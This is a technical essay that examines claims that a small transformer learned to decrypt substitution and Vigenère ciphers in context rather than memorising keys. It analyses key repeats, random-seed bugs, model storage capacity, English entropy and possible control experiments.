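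If this run also used 1.28 million prompts, the birthday calculation predicts about 2,200 pairs of training prompts with the same key. Around 44,000 prompts would have had four-letter keys, and a new random four-letter key would have had a 9% chance of being among them. Across all key lengths, about one test key in 300 would have already appeared in training. That is far too few to affect the overall results, but anyone measuring accuracy separately on four-letter keys would need to exclude the repeats. Judging only by the total number of possible keys, even one repeat would have seemed practically impossible.

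Faulty code can also make a distribution uneven. Random permutations normally come from a shuffling program, and Kelly's *Zero Tolerance for Bias* describes a common mistake in these programs. The faulty program goes through the items in order and swaps each one with an item chosen at random from the whole list. With three items, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of swaps. These cannot divide evenly among the six possible orders, so three of the orders each have a probability of 5/27 and the other three each have a probability of 4/27. The correct method, which Durstenfeld published in 1964, chooses only among the items that do not yet have a final place.

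This mistake hardly affects freshness. In the three-item example, it lowers the effective size from 6 to 5.93. If no key is more than *r* times as likely as it should be, the effective size is at least *K*/*r*. Even if the most common substitution key were a million times too likely, the effective size would be at least 4 × 10²⁰, and the expected number of repeats in 1.28 million prompts would be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

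A biased shuffle weakens the claim that stored keys are useless even more. In the three-item example, B comes first in ten of the 27 cases instead of nine. If a cipher program had a fault like this, some replacements would be more common than others across all keys, including fresh ones. A network could learn these tendencies in training and use them to guess letters that the prompt had not yet shown. It would then do better than the generalising predictor on keys it had never seen, because of something it had memorised about keys.

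### Keys from short or shared seeds

Computers usually produce random numbers with a pseudo-random generator, a program that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a program that shuffles immediately after seeding can produce at most as many different shuffles as there are seeds.

Kelly points out that the 32-bit seeds on many systems allow fewer than 13! different shuffles, since there are only 2³² (about 4.3 billion) such seeds. If a program started from a new 32-bit seed for every prompt, it could produce only about one in 10¹⁷ of the substitution keys, and that set of keys would be fixed before training began.

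With 4.3 billion equally likely seeds and 1.28 million prompts, the birthday calculation gives about 190 repeated keys, so the claim that no key comes up twice in training would almost certainly be false. But the chance that any given test key had appeared in training would still be only about one in 3,400, so a test with 1,000 prompts would probably contain no key seen in training. The accuracy figure would be almost exactly the same as with perfect random numbers.

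Short seeds also leave a pattern that an ideal predictor could exploit. After seven different letters have appeared in the prompt, on average only about 1.3 of the 4.3 billion possible keys would fit by chance, and after eight only 0.07. Anyone with a complete list of the keys could usually identify the right one at that point and decrypt the remaining 18 letters. The same attack is practical against card games. Kelly explains that, with a 32-bit seed, a cheat can prepare a table of every possible deck and use the cards in one hand to narrow down the rest. In 1999 Datamation published an account of a real shuffling program of this kind, made by a company called ASF and used by most online poker games. It took a new seed from the system clock for each deck. There is no reason to think a small transformer would discover such a pattern just from seeing prompts. But if the keys came from short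 seeds, the generalising predictor would no longer be the best possible one.

Longer seeds avoid the problem, even when they are too short to reach every key. Some generators accept 64-bit seeds, which Kelly notes give fewer than 21! shuffles. These seeds can reach only one substitution key in 22 million, but the probability of a repeat among 1.28 million prompts would still be just 4 × 10⁻⁸. A program that sets the seed once and keeps drawing from the same sequence also avoids the problem, because each prompt uses a new part of the sequence.

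A much more serious failure happens when two parts of a program use the same seed. This affected a great deal of machine-learning code that used PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. PyTorch's data loader can prepare training examples in several parallel processes, called workers. On systems that start a worker by copying the main program, each worker also received a copy of the state of NumPy's random number generator, so all the workers produced the same random numbers.

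The release notes for PyTorch 1.9 demonstrate this with a dataset that returns random whole numbers. In version 1.8.1, both workers returned 340 and 7512, and they returned the same numbers on the next pass through the data. Version 1.9 gives each worker its own NumPy seed, and the same test produces eight different numbers. According to *The quest for prng*, a blog post on the subject, Tanel Pärnamaa discovered the problem, examined thousands of public code repositories and found it in the vast majority, including PyTorch's own tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. The post defends the behaviour as a feature.

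If a cipher experiment took its keys from NumPy and used an old data loader with eight workers, its 1.28 million prompts would contain at most 160,000 different keys, each in eight prompts. The messages would still differ because they come from different places in the corpus, so a check for duplicate prompts would not reveal the repeated keys. If the training made several passes through the data, there would be even fewer different keys.

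The risk would be even greater for the test keys. If a second data loader, started from the same main program to produce the test prompts, began from the same state as the first, it would generate the training keys again in the same order. Every test key would then be a training key, even though the key space has 26! keys. A model with a stored list of those keys could recognise the key after a few letters and decrypt the rest.

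Something similar can happen when people set the seeds by hand. NumPy's *Parallel Random Number Generation* warns against the common practice of adding the worker's number to a base seed. With eight workers, a base seed of 100 in training gives seeds 100 to 107. A base seed of 101 in the test gives seeds 101 to 108, so seven of the eight test workers repeat sequences from training. The documentation says that changing the base seed by one or two between runs is "not uncommon". It recommends giving the generator the worker number and base seed as separate numbers, which the generator scrambles together. Even with a million streams, the probability of a clash is then about 2⁻⁸⁸.

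A short seed for each worker is much less of a worry than a short seed for each prompt. The recipe in PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) still cuts worker seeds to 32 bits, but eight workers over 20 passes need only 160 seeds, and the chance that any two match is about three in a million.

Korrapati and colleagues do not mention their random number generator, their seeds or how many different keys their program produced. Nothing in their results suggests a fault, and their code is public. The simplest safeguard in any such experiment is to save every training key and compare the list with the test keys. This takes seconds with 1.28 million keys, and it makes the probability calculation unnecessary.

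### Fresh keys from a small key space

This check works for a key space of any size, so a test key can be fresh even when the space is small. The four-letter alphabet from the earlier example has only 24 keys, but an experimenter could train a model on 23 of them and test it on the last, which would certainly be fresh.

Testing the model on the key left out of training would also be revealing. Suppose that key is BDAC, so that A stands for c and C stands for d. After the pairs B–a and D–b, only two of the 24 keys fit, BDAC and BDCA. The memorising predictor has stored only BDCA, so for the letter A it gives d a probability of 1, which is wrong. The generalising predictor gives c and d a probability of 1/2 each. Once the prompt also shows C–d, the generalising predictor gives c a probability of 1, and no stored key fits. The 23 training keys would take up almost no memory, so the model could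 easily have stored them, and its errors on the left-out key would show if it relied on them.

A large key space has practical advantages. Random test keys are almost certain to be new to the model, even without checking, and the experimenter won't run out of them. It also means the model has seen only a tiny fraction of the possible keys. In the small experiment, the two predictors are hard to tell apart before the first pair. For the letter A, for example, the memorising predictor gives c a probability of 5/23 and the generalising predictor gives it 6/24. They differ clearly only after two pairs. With 1.28 million training keys out of 26!, they differ on almost every prompt that has shown at least five letters.

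A large key space is also not enough to show that the model has learned a general method of decryption. The fixed-length Vigenère model that Korrapati and colleagues trained failed on 20-letter keys, although there are 2 × 10²⁸ such keys and every one used was fresh. The model trained on lengths from 4 to 32 did better, but its accuracy levelled off at about 70%, even with 1,535 pairs in the prompt.

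A simple program written for comparison tries all 29 key lengths. It keeps a separate table of shifts for each length and discards a length as soon as two pairs contradict each other. It decrypts a letter only when all the remaining lengths give the same shift. This program reached 100% accuracy after 32 pairs. It was given the same prompts as the model, with the same 2 × 10⁴⁵ possible keys, so the prompts contained enough information for perfect decryption, and the model had not learned to use all of it.

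The regression model's errors at different prompt lengths are much better evidence of a general method. Garg and colleagues compared the model with least squares, the best possible method for their problem, and found similar errors at every number of examples they tried. With fewer than 20 examples, many different vectors fit the data perfectly, and least squares picks the shortest. The transformer's answers were close to the ones this vector gives, so it matched the best possible method even on prompts with too few examples to determine the right answer.

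## Training without repeats and the limits of storage

Korrapati and colleagues' argument also relies on single-pass training, in which the program generates each prompt afresh and uses it only once. The main benefit is that the training loss measures how well the model does on new prompts, though it doesn't show how the model gets its answers.

Korrapati and colleagues call direct memorisation "infeasible", which literally means that the network has no room for the training data. Testing this claim requires counting bits. The earlier claim, that stored keys are useless on a fresh key, is separate and holds whatever the size of the network.

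### What the training loss measures

A network that trains on the same examples many times can reach a low loss by storing their answers. Researchers therefore usually test it on a hold-out set, which is a group of examples kept out of training. In single-pass training, each new batch serves as a small hold-out set just before the network trains on it.

At step *t* of the cipher experiment, the program draws 64 new prompts, calculates the loss with the current weights $\theta_{t-1}$, and only then changes the weights. The current weights depend on earlier prompts but not on these 64. If $\ell(\theta,P)$ is the loss on prompt *P*, then

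$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{64}\sum_{i=1}^{64}\ell(\theta_{t-1},P_i)\,\Big|\,\theta_{t-1}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(\theta_{t-1},P)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the model's average loss over all the prompts the program could generate, so the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of the model's loss on new prompts. Measuring the loss on the same 64 prompts after the update would tend to underestimate it.

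Blum, Kalai and Langford, in *Beating the Hold-Out*, call this kind of testing progressive validation. Their procedure tests a model on one example, adds that example to the training set, trains again, and moves on to the next example. They proved that the error estimate from *m* examples used this way satisfies the same bound as the estimate from an ordinary hold-out set of *m* examples. The estimated error is too high by more than ε with probability at most $e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$, and the same bound applies to an estimate that is too low. Each model has trained on the earlier test examples, so the test results are not independent of one another. The proof still works because each example is independent of the model it tests.

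The last 1,000 steps of the cipher training used 64,000 prompts. By this bound, the average accuracy over those steps has less than a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong by more than one percentage point. The estimate applies to the average of the models during those steps, not the final model, so it will be slightly below the final model's accuracy if the network is still improving. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) analyses a similar method called "rolling validation" and points out that the method can update the estimate without keeping earlier data.

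The same reasoning applies to changes to the weights. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) observes that a learner with a stream of new examples is performing gradient descent on its generalisation error, the error on examples it has not seen. A single update can leave a trace of a particular key in the weights, but if that key never returns, the trace cannot lower the loss later in training.

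Korrapati and colleagues also plot the loss on separate validation prompts. They take the close resemblance between these curves and the training curves as a sign that the model generalises well. In single-pass training, both curves measure performance on new prompts, so they should agree for any model, including one that has learned nothing. A large gap would have been more informative, since it would suggest that some training data was repeated.

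The guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the training prompts. Suppose a program used three keys but encrypted a new message every time. No prompt would repeat, and the training loss would predict performance on new messages under those three keys, but not under a fourth. Korrapati and colleagues drew a new key for each prompt, so in their case the guarantee extends to new keys.

### A low loss that does not carry over

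Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) show in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* that a low training loss can reveal little about performance on other distributions. They trained transformers with the same number of layers, attention heads and dimensions as the cipher model. Each prompt gave points on a new polynomial, and the model had to predict the value at another point. The coefficients and inputs were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The examples were enough to determine the polynomial exactly.

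The models were nearly perfect on new polynomials from this distribution. Naim and colleagues then kept the inputs the same but drew the coefficients from a wider range. For straight lines, the mean squared error rose from 0.000009 on the original range to 0.04 when the range was twice as wide, 0.62 when three times as wide, and 27 when ten times as wide. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 on the widest range. Least squares remained exact on every range.

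The last normalisation step in a standard transformer causes part of the problem by limiting how large the output can be. But when Naim and colleagues trained a model without that step, its error still rose sharply. Rescaling the numbers in each prompt did not remove the failure either. They found that, on unfamiliar ranges, the model's attention could concentrate on a few of the examples.

They distinguish in-distribution in-context learning, which these models have, from distribution-independent in-context learning, which requires accurate answers for every function in the class, from any examples that determine it. The cipher model cannot fail in quite the same way, because letters have no size. But the model trained on 32-letter Vigenère keys has a similar limitation. It stayed near chance on 20-letter keys, so its training loss was an accurate guide only to its performance on new 32-letter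 keys.

### How Morris and colleagues measure memorisation

Whether the network has room for its training keys depends on how much a network can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure this through compression. If a model gives an outcome probability *p*, an ideal code based on that model can record the outcome in −log₂ *p* bits, so the better a model predicts some data, the fewer bits the data take up.

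A model can predict data well because it has stored them or because it has learned how such data arise. A model that can add does not need to have stored every sum. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model, $\hat\theta$, with a reference model, θ, that stands for general knowledge of the source. The unintended memorisation of an item *x* is the number of bits that the trained model saves beyond what the reference model can already save:

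$$-\log_2 p(x\mid\theta)+\log_2\max\{p(x\mid\hat\theta),\,p(x\mid\theta)\}.$$

They call the rest of the model's information about the data generalisation.

In the four-letter cipher, the generalising predictor serves as the reference. After the pair B–a, if the new letter is D, this predictor assigns probability 1/3 to c, so recording c takes about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3). A model that has stored the keys BADC, BCDA and CDAB assigns probability 1 to c, so recording it takes no bits. If c is correct, the unintended memorisation is about 1.58 bits. When B comes up again, both predictors assign probability 1 to a, and the measure is zero. Copying from the prompt therefore does not count as memorisation by this definition.

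To measure how much a network can store, Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-style transformers on random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. They increased the number of sequences until the total amount stored stopped rising. The limit was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

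This is a lower bound on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Reaching it also took a great deal of repetition. Each run had a million steps of 2,048 sequences, so even with a dataset of eight million sequences, the network saw each one about 250 times. By the end of that run, it had stored only a little over half as much as it did with smaller datasets.

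Song and Ye (2026) used a similar method in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* and got a much lower figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. They were studying grokking, in which a network first fits its training data and only much later succeeds on new cases. To measure capacity, they gave two-layer transformers random inputs with random labels and counted only the information in the labels. The networks had about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters, far fewer than the cipher model's 9.5 million. They also trained with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, and strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Both can make exact storage harder. The cipher training used weight decay too, but at a tenth of the strength.

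Other estimates fall between these two. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), the figure drops to about 1 bit when each fact appears 100 times.

### Whether the keys fit

Storing one substitution key takes log₂ 26! ≈ 88 bits. A list of 250,000 keys therefore takes 22 million bits, and a list of 1.28 million takes 113 million. The table compares these figures with the capacity of a network with 9.5 million parameters.

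| Capacity estimate | Bits per parameter | Network capacity | Keys that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 34 million bits | 387,000 |
| *Physics of Language Models*, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 19 million bits | 215,000 |
| The same kind of facts, 100 presentations | 1 | 9.5 million bits | 107,000 |
| Song and Ye, random labels | 0.785 | 7.5 million bits | 84,000 |

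A list of 1.28 million keys, the number implied by the training settings, is too long to store under any of the estimates. A list of 250,000, the number in Korrapati and colleagues' argument, fits only under the highest estimate. But the order of the keys is irrelevant, and an ideal code that leaves it out needs only 18 million bits for 250,000 keys, so the list would also fit under the second estimate.

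These figures overstate how much the network could memorise because they assume that it stores nothing else, although the model also learned about English. They also come from training with many repeats, whereas each cipher key appeared once. However, some models do memorise text after a single pass. *Democratizing AI* (2025) trained existing language models further on Wikipedia pages and found that models with 70 billion parameters memorised about 5% of the documents after one pass, while models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorised less than 1% even after six. The cipher model is at least a hundred times smaller than any of these, so it is unlikely to have stored many keys exactly after seeing each one once.

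It is therefore reasonable to conclude that memorisation is infeasible for this network, but the huge number of possible keys is a surprisingly small part of the reason. A key space a thousand times larger would add only ten bits to each key. The number of training keys and the size of the network matter much more. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with about 31 million parameters could store all 1.28 million keys, and the smallest standard version of GPT-2 has about 124 million parameters. However, the stored keys would help only in a test that reused them.

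Storage limits also rule out the earlier case of a model that has stored every possible key, if the keys are written out in full. That list would take about 4 × 10²⁸ bits, which no network could hold. This does not show that the network has learned to copy and eliminate instead.

### Training on the same examples again

If networks usually stored the prompts they saw repeatedly, a network trained on a small, fixed set of prompts should do badly on new tasks. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, tested this with conjunctions, which are rules that output 1 only when certain bits have the right values, for example when the second bit is 1 and the sixth is 0. Each prompt contained strings of bits with their outputs under a hidden conjunction, and the model had to predict the output for the next string.

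In the standard experiment by Bhattamishra and colleagues, every prompt was new. Training for 20,000 steps with 64 prompts per step used about 1.3 million conjunctions. There are more than 22 trillion possible conjunctions of 28 bits, so the researchers considered it extremely unlikely that a test conjunction had appeared in training.

The total is misleading because short conjunctions are much more common than long ones. Each bit has a 70% chance of being irrelevant, a 15% chance of having to be 1 and a 15% chance of having to be 0. These probabilities give an effective size of about 40 million. After 1.3 million draws, roughly 1.5% of test conjunctions would already have appeared in training. That is too few to explain the model's perfect accuracy at the end of the prompt, but it is not negligible.

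In the experiment with repeats, each model trained only on a fixed set of *N* prompts, with both the conjunctions and the bit strings fixed. *N* ranged from 128 to 16,384, and each model was tested on newly generated prompts. With 4,096 training prompts, accuracy was already close to perfect, although only about one test conjunction in 10,000 would have been in a training set of that size. Adding layers to the network made almost no difference.

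This is a stricter test than Garg and colleagues' regression experiment with 10,000 vectors, in which the inputs were new each time. The network also had ample opportunity to memorise, since the 4,096 conjunctions contain about 136,000 bits of information, less than half of what Morris and colleagues' smallest network, with 80,000 parameters, could store. The model may well have stored some of them, but it had also learned a method that worked on new ones. Song and Ye found that small networks with room to memorise their training data could generalise without first memorising it, which they attribute to the relative speed of the two kinds of learning.

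Later experiments suggest that repetition can even help. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found that in-context learning appeared about twice as early when some material recurred across training sequences, and about four times as early when it recurred within a sequence. The test data contained no such repetition. The paper also warns that repetition increases the risk of overfitting.

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found a stronger effect in a task without in-context examples. They trained transformers to multiply two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 67. Each model trained on 600 million examples, counting repeats, but the number of different examples varied.

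| Different examples | Average uses of each | Average accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% |
| Newly generated each time | 1 | 3.0% |

Moderate repetition gave by far the best results. With 50 million examples, seven of the 25 models reached 99% accuracy. With 10 million or fewer, the models overfitted, meaning their loss on new problems rose while their training loss kept falling.

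Not every task benefits from repetition in this way. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) compared networks that reused a fixed dataset with networks that always received new data, and found that their test performance was usually close. But Charton and Kempe's results show that training without repeats does not necessarily make a network learn an algorithm. The 30 models they trained on newly generated examples had not learned to multiply after 600 million problems, almost none of them repeated. These models always answered 0, which is correct about 3% of the time.

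## The argument from the size of the message space

Korrapati and colleagues also argue that the messages were too varied to memorise. This variety matters because repeated messages could help a model even if no key ever repeats. A fresh key changes every letter of the ciphertext, but the prompt shows the plaintext of every earlier letter, so a model that has memorised a passage can recognise it there and continue it under any key.

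The paper defines the message space of the substitution cipher as all strings of finite length, which makes it infinite. But its size doesn't show whether messages repeat, because the program takes its messages from OpenWebText, and English text uses a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

### How many messages are likely

The entropy of a source of text, written *H*, is the average number of bits needed to record each new letter, given the letters before it. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, *H* would be log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits, but in English it is much lower. A long passage of *L* letters typically has a probability of about 2^(−*HL*), so about 2^(*HL*) of the 26^*L* possible strings account for nearly all the text anyone is likely to write.

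In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon began by estimating the entropy from frequency tables. Knowing how common each letter is brings the figure down to 4.14 bits. Knowing the previous letter as well gives 3.56, and knowing the previous two about 3.3. To capture longer patterns, he had a person guess the next character of an unfamiliar text until they got it right, and used the number of guesses to bound the entropy. With about 100 characters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

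Shannon's text included spaces, which the cipher messages lack. He considered spaces almost completely redundant in long passages, so removing them leaves nearly the same information in fewer characters. At an average of 4.5 letters per word, his bounds become about 0.7 to 1.6 bits per letter.

Language models give similar results. Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, used Llama-3.3-70B to predict 925 stories from Reddit and measured 3.7 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, that is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, or 1.1 to 1.5 per letter without spaces. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, also got results within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context. Their estimate was still falling slowly at 10,000 characters of context, so no single value of *H* is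 exactly right.

The table uses 1.5 bits per letter, which is too low for short passages because there is little context for predicting the first few letters. The last column therefore adds up a separate entropy for each position, using Shannon's figures and rough interpolations between them.

| Letters | All possible strings | Likely messages at 1.5 bits per letter | Likely messages, adjusted for early letters |
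|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 33,000 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| 20 | 2.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴¹ | 1.4 × 10⁴⁵ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ |

Only about one 100-letter string in 10⁹¹ is a likely message, but that still leaves far too many likely messages for a repeat to happen by chance. There are few enough likely ten-letter strings that repeats are certain. Among 1.28 million messages, the birthday calculation predicts roughly 3,000 pairs with the same first ten letters.

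Even this is an underestimate, because some likely messages are much more common than others. The effective size of a distribution is never more than 2 to the power of its entropy, and is usually less. For single letters, there are 26 possibilities and 2 to the power of the entropy is about 18, but the effective size is only 15.

### Repeated openings and repeated passages

Two prompts begin the same way only if their messages start with the same letters and their keys encrypt those letters in the same way. On average, a test prompt shares its first pair with about 3,300 of the 1.28 million training prompts, its first two pairs with at least nine, and its first three with at least 0.04.

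The model is trained repeatedly on the same short openings because the loss counts its predictions at every position. But a repeated opening does not determine the next letter, because prompts that begin with the same pair continue with different letters under different keys. The model can learn at most how often each letter comes next, and the best possible predictor would also use those frequencies.

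Longer passages, by contrast, repeat because people copy them. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Open Web Text Corpus* (2019), deduplication removed documents from OpenWebText that were more than 50% similar to another, leaving about eight million. This removes copies of whole articles, but not legal notices or quotations that appear in otherwise different articles.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted how often each 400-character sequence occurs in OpenWebText. Millions of sequences occur ten or more times. There are fewer separate repeated passages than this because the sequences overlap. A repeated passage of 1,000 characters contains 601 of them.

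The same thing happens in C4, a larger web corpus. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) found no exact duplicate documents in it. But *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 7% of C4's tokens were in passages of at least 50 tokens that also occurred elsewhere in the training data. One 61-word passage, which seems to come from a template for wedding-design websites, occurred 61,036 times in the training data and 61 times in the validation data.

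So the claim of "no repeated messages" may be true of whole messages, but passages within them were almost certainly repeated. Whether it is true of whole messages depends on how the program chose them, which Korrapati and colleagues do not explain. If the program picked a document at random each time and always started at the beginning, about 100,000 pairs of training prompts would have had the same message. Starting at a random point, or going through the corpus once in order, would have avoided nearly all of these repeats.

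Repeated passages probably had little effect on the accuracy. The 1.28 million messages could have come from at most 16% of the documents. If each message was 500 letters long, it covered about an eighth of an average document, so a passage with ten copies in the corpus had only about a one in five chance of appearing in training. Kandpal and colleagues found that language models rarely reproduce a passage that occurs only once in their training data, but reproduce a passage with ten copies about 1,000 times as often. The smallest model they tested had 117 million parameters, and it reproduced less than a similarly trained model with 345 million. The cipher model has only 9.5 million. It may have memorised a few very common notices, but these would make up a tiny part of any test.

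### Statistics without stored messages

Even if no passage repeated, a model could memorise a lot about the messages. For example, it could store how often each two-letter sequence occurs. This takes a table of 26 × 26 = 676 numbers, or about 11,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A table for three-letter sequences has 17,576 numbers and takes about 280,000 bits. Either would fit easily in the cipher model, even under the lowest estimate of its storage capacity, 7.5 million bits.

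Neither table contains a message. If we split OpenWebText at random into two halves and made a table from each, the tables would be almost identical, even though the halves share very few passages. A model with the first table would predict letters in the second half about as well as in the first. This would count as generalisation by Morris and colleagues' definition, because a reference model that knows English would make the same predictions.

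As the sequences get longer, the difference between statistics and stored text becomes less clear. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compares new text from Wikipedia with a training set from the same source. Only 6% of the two-word sequences in the new text, and 31% of the three-word sequences, are absent from the training set. A model that had stored every two- and three-word sequence in its training set would therefore have stored most of the short phrases in a new message, and could use those fragments even though the message as a whole was new.

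The number of possible messages is therefore evidence against recall of whole messages, but it has almost no bearing on whether the model uses what it has learned about English. Measuring that requires cases where only knowledge of English can help, or where it cannot help at all, and Korrapati and colleagues' experiments include both.

### The first 32 letters of a Vigenère message

The model trained on 32-letter Vigenère keys easily beat the simple decoders on the first 32 letters of English messages, before the key repeated. Korrapati and colleagues suggest that it can "partially infer or generalize key offsets even for unseen positions", where an offset is the shift at one position of the key. Doing so is impossible if the key letters are independent and uniformly random.

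Number the letters of the alphabet from 0 to 25. Let $m_i$ be the *i*th plaintext letter, $k_i$ the shift at that position and $c_i = m_i + k_i \pmod{26}$ the ciphertext letter. Let *h* be everything the prompt has shown before $c_i$, which determines all the earlier shifts. When *i* is at most 32, $k_i$ is a new random shift that is independent of both *h* and the message. For any plaintext letter *x* and ciphertext letter *y*, therefore,

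$$P(c_i=y\mid m_i=x,\,h)=P(k_i=y-x \bmod 26\mid m_i=x,\,h)=\frac{1}{26}.$$

Every plaintext letter is equally likely to produce *y*, so seeing *y* does not make any of them more or less probable. By Bayes's rule,

$$P(m_i=x\mid c_i=y,\,h)=P(m_i=x\mid h).$$

The earlier shifts do not help either, because the program chose them independently of the message. The best possible prediction of $m_i$ therefore depends only on the earlier plaintext. A model can still work out a likely shift by subtracting its guess for the plaintext letter from the ciphertext letter, but it has to make that guess without knowing the shift.

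The same reasoning proves the security of the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a new random shift for every letter. The textbook *Cryptography* notes that Gilbert Vernam described the system in 1917, and that people believed it was unbreakable for decades before Shannon developed the theory to prove it. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains that the guarantee requires a key at least as long as the message. In this experiment, the guarantee ends at the 33rd letter, where the shifts start to repeat.

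For the first 32 letters, then, the model's task is Shannon's guessing game. In his experiment, the first guess was right 47% of the time after three characters and about 64% of the time after 8 to 14. Some of those characters were spaces, which are easy to guess, but even if every space was guessed correctly, the 64% falls only to about 56% for letters alone. The game is harder for the cipher model because its text has no spaces to mark the ends of words. But the better of the two simple decoders always guesses e until it has identified the shift, and is right only about one time in eight. Using the patterns of English could therefore easily make the model much more accurate than either simple decoder.

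This lead disappeared on messages of random letters, where always guessing e is right one time in 26, but accuracy from the 33rd letter on was still 100%. The proof also explains both results. Earlier plaintext doesn't help predict the next random letter, but the model can still reuse a shift once the prompt has revealed it.

Korrapati and colleagues attribute the lead on English largely to "implicit knowledge of English letter frequencies". This is closer to the truth than their suggestion about unseen shifts, but not quite right. A predictor that knows only the letter frequencies can do no better than guess e every time, as the decoder already does. To beat the decoder, the model must also use the preceding letters, for example by predicting h after t or recognising an unfinished word.

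The proof depends on how the program drew the keys, which the paper describes only as "randomly chosen keywords". If the keywords were English phrases, the earlier shifts would help predict the next one, so the ciphertext would give information about the plaintext. But a model that had learned to exploit this would have kept some of its lead on random messages, because the keys would be just as predictable. The loss of the lead therefore suggests that the key letters were random, or at least that the model had not learned to predict them.

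### Random letters under the substitution cipher

Korrapati and colleagues also tested the substitution model on random letters. They report that its accuracy remained "very close" to that of the two simple decoders, but again give no figures. They take this as evidence that the model has learned a general decryption algorithm. That claim is easier to judge if we know how accurate copying alone would be.

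When all 26 letters are equally likely, the earlier formula for the lookup decoder's expected accuracy after *j* pairs becomes

$$1-\left(\frac{25}{26}\right)^j.$$

A better decoder would guess among the unused letters when the next letter is new. If the prompt has shown *d* different letters, the next letter is new with probability (26 − *d*)/26, and the guess is then right with probability 1/(26 − *d*). The product is 1/26 for any *d* below 26. Guessing therefore adds 3.8 percentage points at first, and less once there is a real chance that the prompt has shown the whole alphabet.

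| Pairs in the prompt | Copying only, English | Copying only, random letters | Best possible, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 32% | 36% |
| 26 | 76% | 64% | 68% |
| 50 | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| 60 | 92% | 90% | 94% |
| 100 | 96% | 98% | 99.6% |

The letter-frequency decoder reaches the best possible accuracy on random letters, because any unused letter is as good a guess as any other. So the two simple decoders are never more than four points apart. A model whose accuracy is very close to both is doing nearly as well as possible, but it could be doing little more than copying.

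Korrapati and colleagues also observe that the model needs more examples on random letters than on English to reach the same accuracy, which they expected because the test differs from the training. But the lookup decoder, which has had no training, shows the same effect. It needs about 50 pairs to reach 90% on English and 59 on random letters, because common English letters turn up sooner. By 100 pairs it is more accurate on random letters, because the prompt may still not have shown some rare English letters.

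The test shows that the model can copy when the surrounding text is not English. A model that relied more on what it had learned about English than on the pairs in the prompt would have made mistakes on letters it had already seen, and its accuracy would have fallen well below the lookup decoder's. The test does not show whether the model also rules out letters that already have a partner. Measuring accuracy only on new letters would show this. After 16 different letters, a model that rules out their partners should be right on 10% of new letters, while one that guesses from the whole alphabet should be right on 3.8%.

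The accuracy also doesn't show whether the model is still relying on English when it guesses. On random text, where rare letters are as likely as common ones, a model that always picks the most common unused letter will be right as often as one that picks at random. The loss would show the difference, because it would be higher for a model that assigns high probabilities to common letters.

### A task with nothing to learn from the prompt

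The first 32 letters of the Vigenère task are a useful control because the pairs in the prompt contain no information about the next shift. An experimenter could extend this to the whole prompt by drawing a new key for every letter. The prompts would look the same, but the one-time-pad proof shows that no number of pairs would help with the cipher. Any success would have to come from the messages or from a fault in the experiment.

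*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses a related control with large language models. It compares a reversible word substitution with one that has no consistent inverse, and the models do better on the reversible one. The comparison is informative because both substitutions disrupt the text, but only the reversible one gives the model a rule it can learn from the examples.

For the cipher model, it would be best to train a second network from scratch on the control task, because the original model has learned to reuse letter pairs from the prompt. If the prompt contains O–l and the next letter is another O, it will probably answer l, which is usually wrong when every letter has a new key. Its score on the control could therefore understate its knowledge of English. Copying wouldn't help a network trained only on the control, so its accuracy would show how much a network of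 that size can learn about the messages from the same amount of training.

The control network's accuracy is a better baseline than always guessing e. If the network beats that guess, it has stored statistics about how letters follow one another. On the first 32 letters of the Vigenère task, the original model should do about as well as the control network. If it does clearly better, information about the keys is leaking, perhaps because the program used the same random seeds in training and testing or the keys follow a pattern.

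The control is even simpler when the messages are random letters. Neither knowledge of English nor the pairs can help, so the expected accuracy without a leak is 1/26, or 3.85%. In a test with 100,000 independent letters, the standard error is 0.06 percentage points, so a score of 4.1% would be strong evidence of a leak.

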